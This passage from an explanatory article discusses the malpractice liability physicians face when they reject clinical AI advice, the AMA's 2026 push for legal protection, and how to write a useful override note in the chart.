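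The argument against the log is that it makes disagreeing with the AI risky. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree because a lawyer will use the disagreement against them if they are wrong. They can protect themselves by ordering another scan, a practice known as defensive medicine, but the patient bears the anxiety and discomfort. Suppose a radiologist would reject 100 AI flags, of which 98 are false alarms. Ordering follow-up scans for all 100 patients might catch the two real abnormalities, but 98 people would have a scan they didn't need.

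The experiments make this fear plausible, but they measured jurors' reactions, not what physicians do when they know a log exists. Lawsuits are also fairly rare. Fierce Healthcare's *Medical professional liability premiums rise for 7th straight year* reports on an American Medical Association survey in which 1.8% of physicians said they had been sued in the past year and 28.7% at some point in their careers. Physicians may still change their behaviour to avoid a lawsuit, since being sued would be very unpleasant even if it is rare.

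The Johns Hopkins researchers who described AI as an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians think the law adds to it. They argue that too much responsibility shifts from the vendor or hospital to the physician, because people see the physician as controlling the technology. In Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, co-author Shefali Patil says physicians are being forced to flawlessly interpret a technology that even its creators can't fully explain. The researchers want laws that clarify who is responsible when AI contributes to harm.

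On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) House of Delegates adopted a policy to seek laws protecting physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. When a defective product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and hospitals and insurers that require physicians to use a particular product to be held responsible for any harmful errors that result.

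The AMA's argument is strongest when the physician couldn't have known about the problem. For example, an AI tool might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results that the physician has no way to check. Holding the physician responsible for that makes little sense and gives the vendor less reason to fix the problem.

Protecting physicians who reject AI advice is harder to justify. Malpractice law already allows a physician to reject advice for a good reason, so a broad shield would mainly help those who had no good reason, including someone who closed a correct warning without reading it. The patient might then have nobody to sue, because the physician would be immune and the vendor's product, which gave the right advice, wasn't defective. A narrower law could bar courts from treating disagreement with AI as evidence of negligence in itself, while keeping physicians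 liable for careless decisions. That would address the bias the mock juries showed without removing the patient's claim.

In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that people held hospitals more responsible for harm when AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. The reaction was milder when the physician had worked interactively with the AI. Many people who say they would sue never do, but evidence that a physician questioned the AI's advice may still help the hospital as well as the physician.

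A hospital that pressures physicians to agree with its AI tools could create a different legal problem. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, a California law will require health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI.

### What to write when overriding the tool

A useful override note records what the tool advised, what the physician did instead, the facts behind that choice and what should happen if the patient gets worse. It should also include any important fact the tool didn't have and any say the patient had in the decision.

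For a patient like the man with the headache, but who doesn't take a blood thinner, the note might be:

> Software recommends CT head after fall. Not ordered. Patient and wife confirm no blood thinners. Did not pass out, no vomiting or memory loss, neurological examination normal. Our head-injury guideline does not call for a scan. Discussed with patient, who agrees. Wife will stay tonight and bring him back if he vomits, becomes drowsy or the headache worsens.

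The longer note takes about a minute to write and gives a reviewer or an expert witness something to check. The reason in the original log, "Normal examination, low risk", leaves out the most important question, which was whether the patient took blood thinners. To write the longer note, the physician would have had to ask, and the answer would probably have led to a scan.

A reviewer learns almost nothing from an override note that says only "AI wrong" or "clinical judgement". Pasting the same paragraph into every override is worse, because a lawyer can show the jury the same words in 50 other charts. Writing a full note for every trivial alert would waste time, so a department could ask for one only when the tool warns of serious harm.

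A physician who later remembers something important can add it in a new entry that shows the date it was written. Quietly editing the original is dangerous because the audit trail will usually show the change, and a jury may then doubt the rest of the chart.
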